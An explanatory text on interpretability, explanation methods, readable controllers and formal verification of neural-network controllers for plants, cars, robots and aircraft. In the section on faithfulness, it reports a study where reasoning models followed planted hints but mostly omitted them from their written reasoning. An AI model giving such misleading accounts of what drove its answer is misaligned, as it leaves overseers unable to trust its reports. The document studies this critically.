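A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output. For a controller that steers by camera, the simplest method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The map may show that the car braked because of pixels around a crossing, but not how the network interpreted them. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), a study of two driving models, adds that heatmaps are poorly suited to showing the influence of lighting or the car's own speed. In one model, the network's image processing also produced a bright patch at the centre of the map that could obscure the real signal.

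A local surrogate is a simple formula that imitates the model near one case. To explain why the tank network from the earlier example gave the pump 4 volts, the method would make many small changes to the water levels and the target and record the resulting voltages. It would then fit a formula to them, giving most weight to the cases closest to the original. The formula might show that each extra centimetre of water lowers the voltage by about 2 volts. If the network switches the pump to full power once the level drops below 3 centimetres, a formula fitted around 5 centimetres will not show it.

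A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different decision, such as a level of 6.2 centimetres instead of 5.8. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that people find such contrasts natural, but that researchers have applied them to reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. In a real plant, the method would also have to avoid proposing physically impossible states.

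Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and some driving models now do the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) observe that this text is an additional output and does not identify the internal features the planner used to choose its path.

### What a Shapley value leaves out

Shapley values divide a prediction among the factors behind it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share the gains of cooperation fairly among players in a game. For example, in a model that predicts the risk of a power line overloading, factor A might be a neighbouring line being out for maintenance, and factor B might be strong output from wind farms.

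| Factors present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A alone | 0.3 |
| B alone | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

The method adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

A first, then B: A adds 0.2, B adds 0.6

B first, then A: B adds 0.1, A adds 0.7

credit for A = (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45

credit for B = (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35

The credits add up to 0.8, the whole rise in risk from 0.1 to 0.9, but they don't show the reason for most of that rise. A alone adds 0.2 and B alone adds 0.1, so the risk with both would be 0.4 if the effects simply added up. The remaining 0.5 appears only when A and B occur together.

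A second model with no interaction could predict 0.55 for A alone, 0.45 for B alone and 0.9 for both, and produce the same credits. The difference matters to an operator who can bring the neighbouring line back into service but cannot calm the wind. Removing A cuts the risk from 0.9 to 0.2 in the first model, but only to 0.45 in the second. An operator who expected the risk to fall by A's credit of 0.45 would be right about the second model but would badly underestimate the reduction of 0.7 in the first.

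Extended versions of the method report interactions between pairs of factors, but 30 factors form 435 pairs, which is a lot to read during an alarm. Calculating exact credits for 30 factors would take about a billion predictions, so software estimates them from a sample. To leave a factor out of a prediction, the software has to replace its value with another number. Someone must choose that number, and different choices give different credits.

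### Is an explanation faithful to the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output. People cannot judge this by whether the explanation looks sensible, as Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. A saliency map that reflects what the network had learned should then change completely. Some methods passed this test, including simple gradient maps. The maps from another method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed because it mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some maps still looked much like those from a properly trained network. A method that passes these tests can still be wrong in other ways.

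Language models' written reasoning has a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may no longer be typical, but the experiment still shows that a fluent chain of reasoning can leave out what drove the answer. An operator who asked a planning agent why it recommended a relay setting could get a sound engineering argument that played little part in the choice.

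### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), in which Jeamin Koo and colleagues put 64 drivers in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("car is braking") drove worse, while those who heard only the reason ("obstacle ahead") drove better. Those who heard both drove most safely but were annoyed by the messages. The designers wrote the messages and knew they were true, so the experiment shows what faithful explanations can achieve but doesn't test how well post hoc methods work.

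Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked 30 people to direct unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended plans. The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight. Participants were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when the display showed more of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and their workload did not rise. This task is closer to oversight than those in most studies, because participants had to catch the agent's mistakes.

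Studies of explainable reinforcement learning mostly measure whether people understand the agent. In a 2019 experiment by Andrew Anderson and colleagues, 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. They were shown saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, both, or neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's behaviour significantly better than those who saw neither. In a study with 120 participants, Prashan Madumal and colleagues (2020) found that causal explanations helped people predict a StarCraft II agent's moves better than two other kinds of explanation did. Prediction is useful to a supervisor, but neither experiment tested whether people would stop the agent in time.

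Other experiments found that explanations can do harm. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate flat prices with the help of a model. People who saw a simple model's full workings could predict its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct, which would strengthen automation bias.

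These mixed results may depend on whether an explanation gives people information they do not already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies this idea to two earlier sets of experiments. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They made little difference when people judged whether a review was positive or negative, because readers could already see nearly everything the explanations pointed out. Researchers can easily test for this by first measuring how well people do without explanations. In a control room, the idea suggests explaining what the instruments do not show, such as the controller's prediction of what will happen next.

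Developers also need to test explanations on people rather than on other models. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people used explanations to tell AI-written text from human writing. With ordinary explanations, a language model standing in for the participants was right 76.4% of the time, while real people did little better than chance. The researchers then trained the explanations on records of human decisions, which raised people's accuracy to 63.8%, still a poor rate for someone overseeing a plant.

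The largest synthesis favours explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and they gained more when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). The researchers call the comparison between studies with and without explanations exploratory. Those studies may differ in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their 2024 analysis of 370 effects, mostly from older kinds of AI, found that explanations had no significant effect on whether a person and an AI together did better than the better of the two alone.

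The main result is less reassuring for oversight than it looks. Across the 171 effects where researchers also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Some people in those teams rejected good advice or accepted bad advice, and a supervisor's value lies in telling the two apart. A plant that already tests its operators with deliberate errors could run the same test with and without explanations.

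### Reading the computation inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its output from the numbers inside it. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has numbers, so a single number seldom has a single meaning.

A common tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder. Let x be the list of numbers that one layer produces at a given moment. The autoencoder learns a set of directions u₁, u₂ and so on, called features, and rebuilds x as

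x ≈ b + α₁ · u₁ + α₂ · u₂ + …

where b is a constant and each α gives the strength of one feature. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt x and the total of the α values, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers then name each feature after whatever is happening when it is active, for example "gripper near the bowl". A name found this way shows only that two things occur together. To check that the network uses the feature, they hold it at a high value while the system runs and see whether the behaviour changes as the name predicts. This is known as steering.

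The method works better in some networks than others. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that a robot policy contains cleanly separated features, since a robot can complete a task without having learned anything general about it.

### A game, two driving studies and some robots

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most complete accounts of a learned policy, for a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network stores its plans in a form the researchers could read without an autoencoder. Certain internal grids, called channels, each stand for a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will later be pushed that way. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative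 values that spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold plans cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The account also led to a successful prediction. By strengthening the connections that extend paths, the researchers enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Yet they could not label 21 of the 96 channels, even in a game with simple rules and perfect information.

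Driving models are much harder to interpret. Gagvani and colleagues applied autoencoders to a planner that uses one front camera. Without labels, they found groups of features that matched the planned route (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy. This is a modest result, because the route is one of the planner's inputs. A more demanding test compared two things for each feature: how strongly it responded when the researchers edited a red light, stop sign or pedestrian into the picture, and how much the car braked when they turned the feature up by hand. The two agreed in direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and their correlation was only 0.172. All the tests used recorded scenes, so the car's actions never changed what it saw next.

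Motzkus and Bernhard found faults that an engineer could investigate. In one model, features for a car ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because queues and red lights often occur together in the training data. In the other, removing the rear camera changed none of the features. Switching off three suspicious features in the first model raised its overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The car stayed within the drivable area more often but made less progress. The researchers still consider fully understanding such features and their interactions largely an open problem.

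The robot studies concern policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Many succeed more than 90% of the time in simulation but fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. To find out why, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the robot faced another. One policy repeated the movement from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, though another did so only about half the time. On a real arm, the researchers replayed a recording after moving the block 10 to 15 centimetres, and in all 50 attempts the gripper closed where the block used to be. The recorded activity evidently encoded a location rather than the general action of picking up a block. Ordinary testing had already revealed the weakness when objects were moved, and the internal study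 helped explain it.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a robot policy's internal features to raise alarms. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too soon. Their monitor reports an early decision to close if the feature for closing the gripper is active before the feature for being near the bowl. In simulated tasks with one policy, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the policy's unnamed internal numbers caught 95% of failures and raised twice as many false alarms.

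The monitor was much better at detecting failures than at explaining them. A language model turned the monitor's record into a short diagnosis, which gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for another simulated policy and 3 of 8 on a real robot. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the limited list of concepts they had defined. An operator would do well to act on the alarm but treat the diagnosis as a guess.

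### Could an engineer sign such an account?

An engineer can sign off on the proportional rule for the earlier water tank because its two numbers determine the voltage at every water level. A list of named features gives the engineer much less information about what a controller will do. Even correct names can mislead anyone who acts on them. In one policy that Ahmed and colleagues studied, the feature for moving in one direction reliably accompanied that movement, but turning it up reduced the share of steps in which the arm moved that way from 36% to 6%.

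Readings of a model's internal features can also be unstable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences without changing their meaning and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, replacing one word with a synonym could change roughly nine of the 20, and rephrasing the whole sentence could change about 15. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, a synonym could change about two or three, and a full rephrasing about six. In the paper's example, features for workplace culture replaced features for growing a pathogen, and an auditor relying on them would have approved a dangerous request. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since GPT-2's next word also changed for 21% of the single-synonym edits. The equivalent test for a physical controller would be to add a little sensor noise.

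The most serious gap is completeness, because an autoencoder only approximates the network. Grant and colleagues ran one robot policy on an autoencoder's reconstruction of its internal activity. The autoencoder, which averaged over the steps of a planned movement, reproduced more than 95% of the variation in that activity, yet the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The small remainder contained almost everything that mattered for control. Autoencoders that treated each step separately preserved the behaviour, so the problem can be reduced, but a good statistical fit does not prove that an explanation is complete.

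In their 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. No driving or robot study described here comes close to a full account of a controller. An engineer could already sign a narrower statement, such as one giving the share of failures that a feature-based alarm caught in a specified set of trials. That statement would be based on testing and would be just as valid if nobody had named the features.

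## Can controllers be built that people can read?

Instead of trying to explain a neural network, engineers can replace it with something people can read, such as a formula, a short program or a set of if-then rules. They can still use machine learning to find the replacement. A controller is interpretable if its own decision rule is simple enough for a person to follow. Researchers disagree about how much using one reduces performance.

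### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, the user cannot tell which one.

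Rudin calls it a "myth" that readable models must be less accurate. She writes that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when each input has a clear meaning. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the method did.

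She also gives a reason to expect this. Limited data usually allow many different models that are almost equally accurate, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. But that doesn't make the simple one easy to find. One approach is to search for the model that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ · number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Rudin concedes that such searches can take a lot of computing, and that experts have to decide what counts as readable in their field.

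Rudin's best-known example is weaker evidence about neural networks. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. However, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if the company published it.

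London and Krishnan question whether people need a readable model if they can verify its performance. Rudin's evidence also comes from prediction, where one error does not lead to the next as it does in control. Her condition about meaningful inputs holds for a tank or a distillation column, where the controller reads levels, temperatures and flows, but not for a controller that reads camera images.

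Rudin proposes that regulators could ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report how well readable models do on the same task. That requirement would have supplied the comparison with a readable controller that is missing from the Yokkaichi case.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

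A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For the tank, the first question might be whether the level is below 6 centimetres. Trees are hard to train directly by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and it scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. They trained a neural network first and then copied it into a tree, using an algorithm they named VIPER:

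1. Run the current controller many times and record the states it meets. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Look up what the network would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state a weight according to how much a mistake there would cost.
4. Draw a training set in proportion to the weights and fit a new tree to it.
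5. Repeat, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

Running the tree in the first step matters because the tree's mistakes lead to states the network would have avoided. If the network never lets the tank get nearly full, recordings of the network contain no examples of how to handle a nearly full tank.

The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the network chooses every action, and Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first takes action a and the network chooses the rest. The minimum is over all possible actions, so the weight is the reward lost by taking the worst one. Suppose V is −20 at 6 centimetres, where the worst voltage lowers the total to −22, and −30 near the rim, where the worst voltage lowers it to −90. The weights are then 2 and 60, so the state near the rim appears 30 times as often in the training set.

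The table compares the trees with the networks they copied. Each node in a tree is either a question or an action. The first three scores are the highest possible.

| Simulated task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| A simplified version of the video game Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

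The trees lost little or no performance, but they became much larger as the tasks got harder. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 and six times as many to gain the last point. So performance does trade off against size. Some of this trade-off may come from the algorithm, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees could be smaller without performing worse. Weighting the states already makes the trees much smaller. An older copying method without weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score.

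The simplified Pong game shows how an engineer can find and fix a fault in a tree. Bastani and colleagues used a proof tool to look for starting positions from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They examined the tree, found the region where it chose a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top so that it would choose a safer action there. A second check found no way for the tree to lose.

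The original network did not lose from that position, so the copying may have introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults. Retraining might have fixed a fault in the network, but it could also have changed how the network behaved elsewhere.

A decision tree can be useful even if the network still does the controlling. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) describes how a tree copied from a network that schedules jobs on a computer cluster helped researchers choose the network's reward.

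### A short program and its faults

Language models can also be used to find readable rules, because they can write programs. In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) gave a language model two of the best control programs so far and instructed it to write a better one. A simulator scored the result, the best programs went into a database, and the process repeated until the model had written about 10,000 programs. The finished controller runs without the language model.

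One task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. The best program does the following, where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the speed of rotation, and u is the motor's push, which can range from −1 to 1:

if |θ| < 0.5: u = −5 · θ − 0.9 · ω

otherwise: u = 1 if ω > 0, −1 if ω < 0, and 0 if ω = 0

Away from the top, the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction it is moving, so each swing goes higher. Within about 29 degrees of upright, the program switches to the proportional and derivative terms of a PID rule, which push the pendulum back towards upright and damp its motion.

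An engineer reviewing this program might ask what happens when the pendulum hangs straight down at rest. Its speed is zero, so the motor does nothing and the pendulum stays there. Simulations that start from random angles would almost never reveal this, because gravity sets the pendulum moving. The engineer can fix it by making the motor push in either direction when the speed is zero.

Bosio and Mueller's paper contains a different error, in its translation of the program into mathematics. The program, which worked, reverses the sign of the angle before using it. The translation leaves this out and gives 5 · θ, which would push the pendulum away from upright. Anyone who knows that the push must oppose the tilt can spot the mistake quickly, but a reviewer who approved the formula without comparing it with the code would have approved a controller that cannot balance the pendulum.

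In their second task, a moving cup had to catch a ball attached to it by a string. The resulting program was longer and harder to follow. By reading it, Bosio and Mueller found several conditions that could never apply because they referred to positions the cup could not reach. They also saw in the simulation that the ball often bounced off the side of the cup, so they added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is above it. In 10,000 simulated attempts, this change clearly reduced how often the cup failed to catch the ball within 15 seconds.

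A search took about ten hours on one graphics processor. Bosio and Mueller did not compare their programs with neural networks, so these results show that the method can produce readable controllers, but not how much performance, if any, is lost by using them.

### Google's scheduling rule

Google has used a learned but readable rule at large scale, though in a setting where mistakes waste computing capacity and do not endanger people. A scheduler called Borg assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. If a job uses up a machine's memory, the remaining processors may sit idle. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, and they used it to search for a better way to rank the machines. For each machine, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory.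 The rule it found is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg picks the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 free gigabytes gives c = m = 0.5 and a score of −3. A machine with 20 free processors and 16 free gigabytes gives c = 0.1, m = 0.5 and a score of −5.8. The rule selects the smaller machine because the job uses equal shares of that machine's free processors and memory. On the larger one, the job would leave 18 processors free but only 8 gigabytes of memory for them to share.

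An engineer can also see that the formula divides by zero if a job requests no processor capacity, and can check whether Borg ever receives such a job.

Novikov and colleagues preferred the rule to a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and engineers found it easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This supports Rudin's view that readability need not reduce performance, but it doesn't show whether Google would have accepted a rule that performed worse in exchange for readability. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, which limits the harm from a bad score.

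Such deployments still seem to be rare. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a November survey, compares several systems that use simulators or similar tools to score candidate policies for computing infrastructure. AlphaEvolve is the only one with reported production use. Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), adds rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory. AlphaEvolve found these rules in two days, whereas similar work had previously taken people months.

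The same update describes a harder problem from the power grid: choosing generator settings that meet demand without exceeding the network's physical limits. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network for this task, raising the share of cases in which the neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The controller was still a black box, so searching through programs does not always produce a readable controller.

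### Nineteen neurons and a camera

Another approach is to use a neural network small enough to study. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a lane-keeping system whose control part has 19 neurons and 253 connections. This part takes 32 features extracted from a camera image and outputs a steering command. The whole system was 63 times smaller than the best conventional image network, according to Yuan (2020).

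A larger network of a common type called an LSTM did best on recorded drives. On the test track, it drove badly when the researchers added disturbances, while the small network was more robust. A controller's score on recorded data can therefore be a poor guide to how it will drive. No model trained on public roads, including the small network, drove well on the test track, which was narrower and had no lane markings, so the researchers trained separate versions for it.

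Ramin Hasani, one of the researchers, said they could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, according to AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020). Small size does not guarantee this. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) notes that even in compact networks, a behaviour can be spread over many neurons that also do other things. The 32 features also come from image-processing layers that are still hard to read, which *Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024) tries to make more interpretable.

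Trees and programs usually avoid the camera problem by starting from numbers that already have a meaning. Bastani and colleagues' Atari Pong tree uses inputs such as the ball's position and speed, although the network it copied uses images. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent methods for games rely on another neural network to find the objects in each picture. If that network fails, the readable rule acts on wrong information. In the Tempe crash, a readable braking rule would still have depended on software that never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian.

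Rudin suggests a partial solution for images. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as a typical head or wing, and adding up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from, and the comparisons actually determine the decision. People can check which examples the network used, but a neural network still calculates what counts as similar.

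### What readability does not solve

The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, of which 4,879 are endings. An engineer can trace any single decision by answering a series of simple questions. But reviewing every ending at one minute each would take about 81 hours, and the engineer would still have to work out how thousands of decisions combine as the robot runs. Rudin adds that a small change in the data can produce a completely different model, so engineers may have to repeat much of the review after each retraining.

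A short, readable rule can also be wrong, as Boeing's rule for MCAS showed. In another of Bastani and colleagues' experiments, a tree got a perfect score for keeping the pole from falling. But neither the tree nor the original network was guaranteed to bring the pole back to rest upright, a property called stability. Reading the tree would not have helped someone who hadn't thought to require stability. Bastani and colleagues solved the problem by copying a conventional controller designed for stability into a tree with three nodes.

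People may also miss faults that are in plain view, as they did in the experiment on the prices of flats. A company that adopts a readable controller could test its reviewers with planted faults, just as it can test its operators.

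## Can an opaque controller be proved safe?

A computer can check a network that nobody can read, and such checks are useful because people can overlook a fault even in a three-line rule. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. For the water tank, an engineer might want to prove that the network never gives the pump more than 1 volt when the lower tank's level is above 9 centimetres. Testing a thousand such levels would leave the levels between them unchecked, but a proof covers them all. The proof uses the network's 33,700 numbers, but nobody has to know what they mean.

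### A proof small enough to follow

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Take a network with two such units, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 0. The quickest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each quantity in turn:

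x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit gives 0 to 1

x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the second unit gives 0 to 2

the output lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 1 − 0 = 1

This proves only that the output never exceeds 1. No input produces 1, because the first unit reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and then the second unit also gives 1 and the output is 0. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

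A better method keeps track of the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, the second unit can be replaced by x₁ + x₂. The first unit's input z can have either sign, but between −1 and 1 its output never rises above the straight line (z + 1) / 2. So

output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 0.5 − 0.5 · x₁ − 1.5 · x₂ ≤ 0.5

That halves the bound. To get it down to 0, the verifier splits the problem according to the sign of the first unit's input:

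if x₁ ≥ x₂: output = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2 · x₂ ≤ 0

if x₁ < x₂: output = 0 − (x₁ + x₂) ≤ 0

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the proof is complete. Branch and bound automates this. It computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and drops each piece once its bound is tight enough to prove the property. If it finds an input that breaks the property, it stops and reports a counterexample. For instance, the claim that the output always stays below −0.1 fails at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, where the output is 0.

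Each unit whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of these cases by determining the sign of a unit's input in advance, as they did for x₁ + x₂.

A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the units. If it cuts the range of x₁ into strips of width w, interval bounds prove that the output never exceeds w. A hundred strips are enough to prove a limit of 0.01, but no number of strips proves a limit of exactly 0. Each additional input multiplies the number of pieces, so this method works best for controllers that read only a few measurements.

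### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Until 2017, researchers could verify even simple properties only for networks with a few dozen units at most. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks about ten times as large. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

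Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a bad advisory between the tested points.

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve the rest.

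Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also proved a property of the "clear of conflict" score, for cases where the other aircraft is distant and much slower, in 41 networks. Those proofs took about 110 hours altogether, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four networks. It also found an input where one network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

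One result revealed a problem with the property being checked rather than with a network. The property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

These proofs have two gaps. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks that kept the errors small but did not strictly guarantee a correct answer. The proofs also cover only what the networks advise, and Katz and colleagues left for later whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

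### How hard is the problem in theory?

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always quickly found one, or showed that none exists, would also quickly solve a large class of other hard problems.

The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each of which is met if at least one of three statements is true, and asks whether all the conditions can be met at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check a condition on the statements q₁, q₂ and q₃:

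result = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if any of the statements is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up the results for all n conditions, and its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide, for any such network, whether it can output n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but the question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

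Some researchers made a stronger claim, that verification time must grow exponentially with the number of units in the worst cases. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of statements, and on the fact that the translation into a network needs only a few units per statement and condition. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*. The stronger claim has therefore lost its support, though the refutation does not by itself provide a faster verifier. The proof of NP-completeness still stands because it never relied on the hypothesis.

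Worst-case difficulty is weak evidence of how hard it is to check the networks that engineers want to verify. Even 3-SAT puzzles can be manageable. An annual competition for verifiers includes 100 of these puzzles translated into networks, each with up to 100 statements. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100.

### What can verifiers handle now?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit, on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million adjustable numbers. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, as in the example above. It decided 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The field is growing, since only eight teams took part a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner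 and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

ACAS Xu is now an easy test. Three tools decided all 186 problems based on it within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winner took only about two seconds on many of them.

The 94% is not the share of useful properties that verifiers can prove, because participants vote on which benchmarks to include and some of those who propose them remove problems that are too easy. A network's size alone is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million numbers, but some of those properties allowed only one pixel of an image to change. On traffic-sign recognition networks about a hundredth of that size, it proved none of the 45 properties and found counterexamples to 36.

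Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. On one image-classifier benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the overall winner proved 123. ACT may be better at this task, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. Some other benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples to catch them. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

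### From one decision to the whole loop

Proofs about single decisions don't show whether the tank will ever overflow. Control theory has methods for such questions, but they were developed for systems described by explicit equations. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that this makes the methods hard to apply directly to learned systems.

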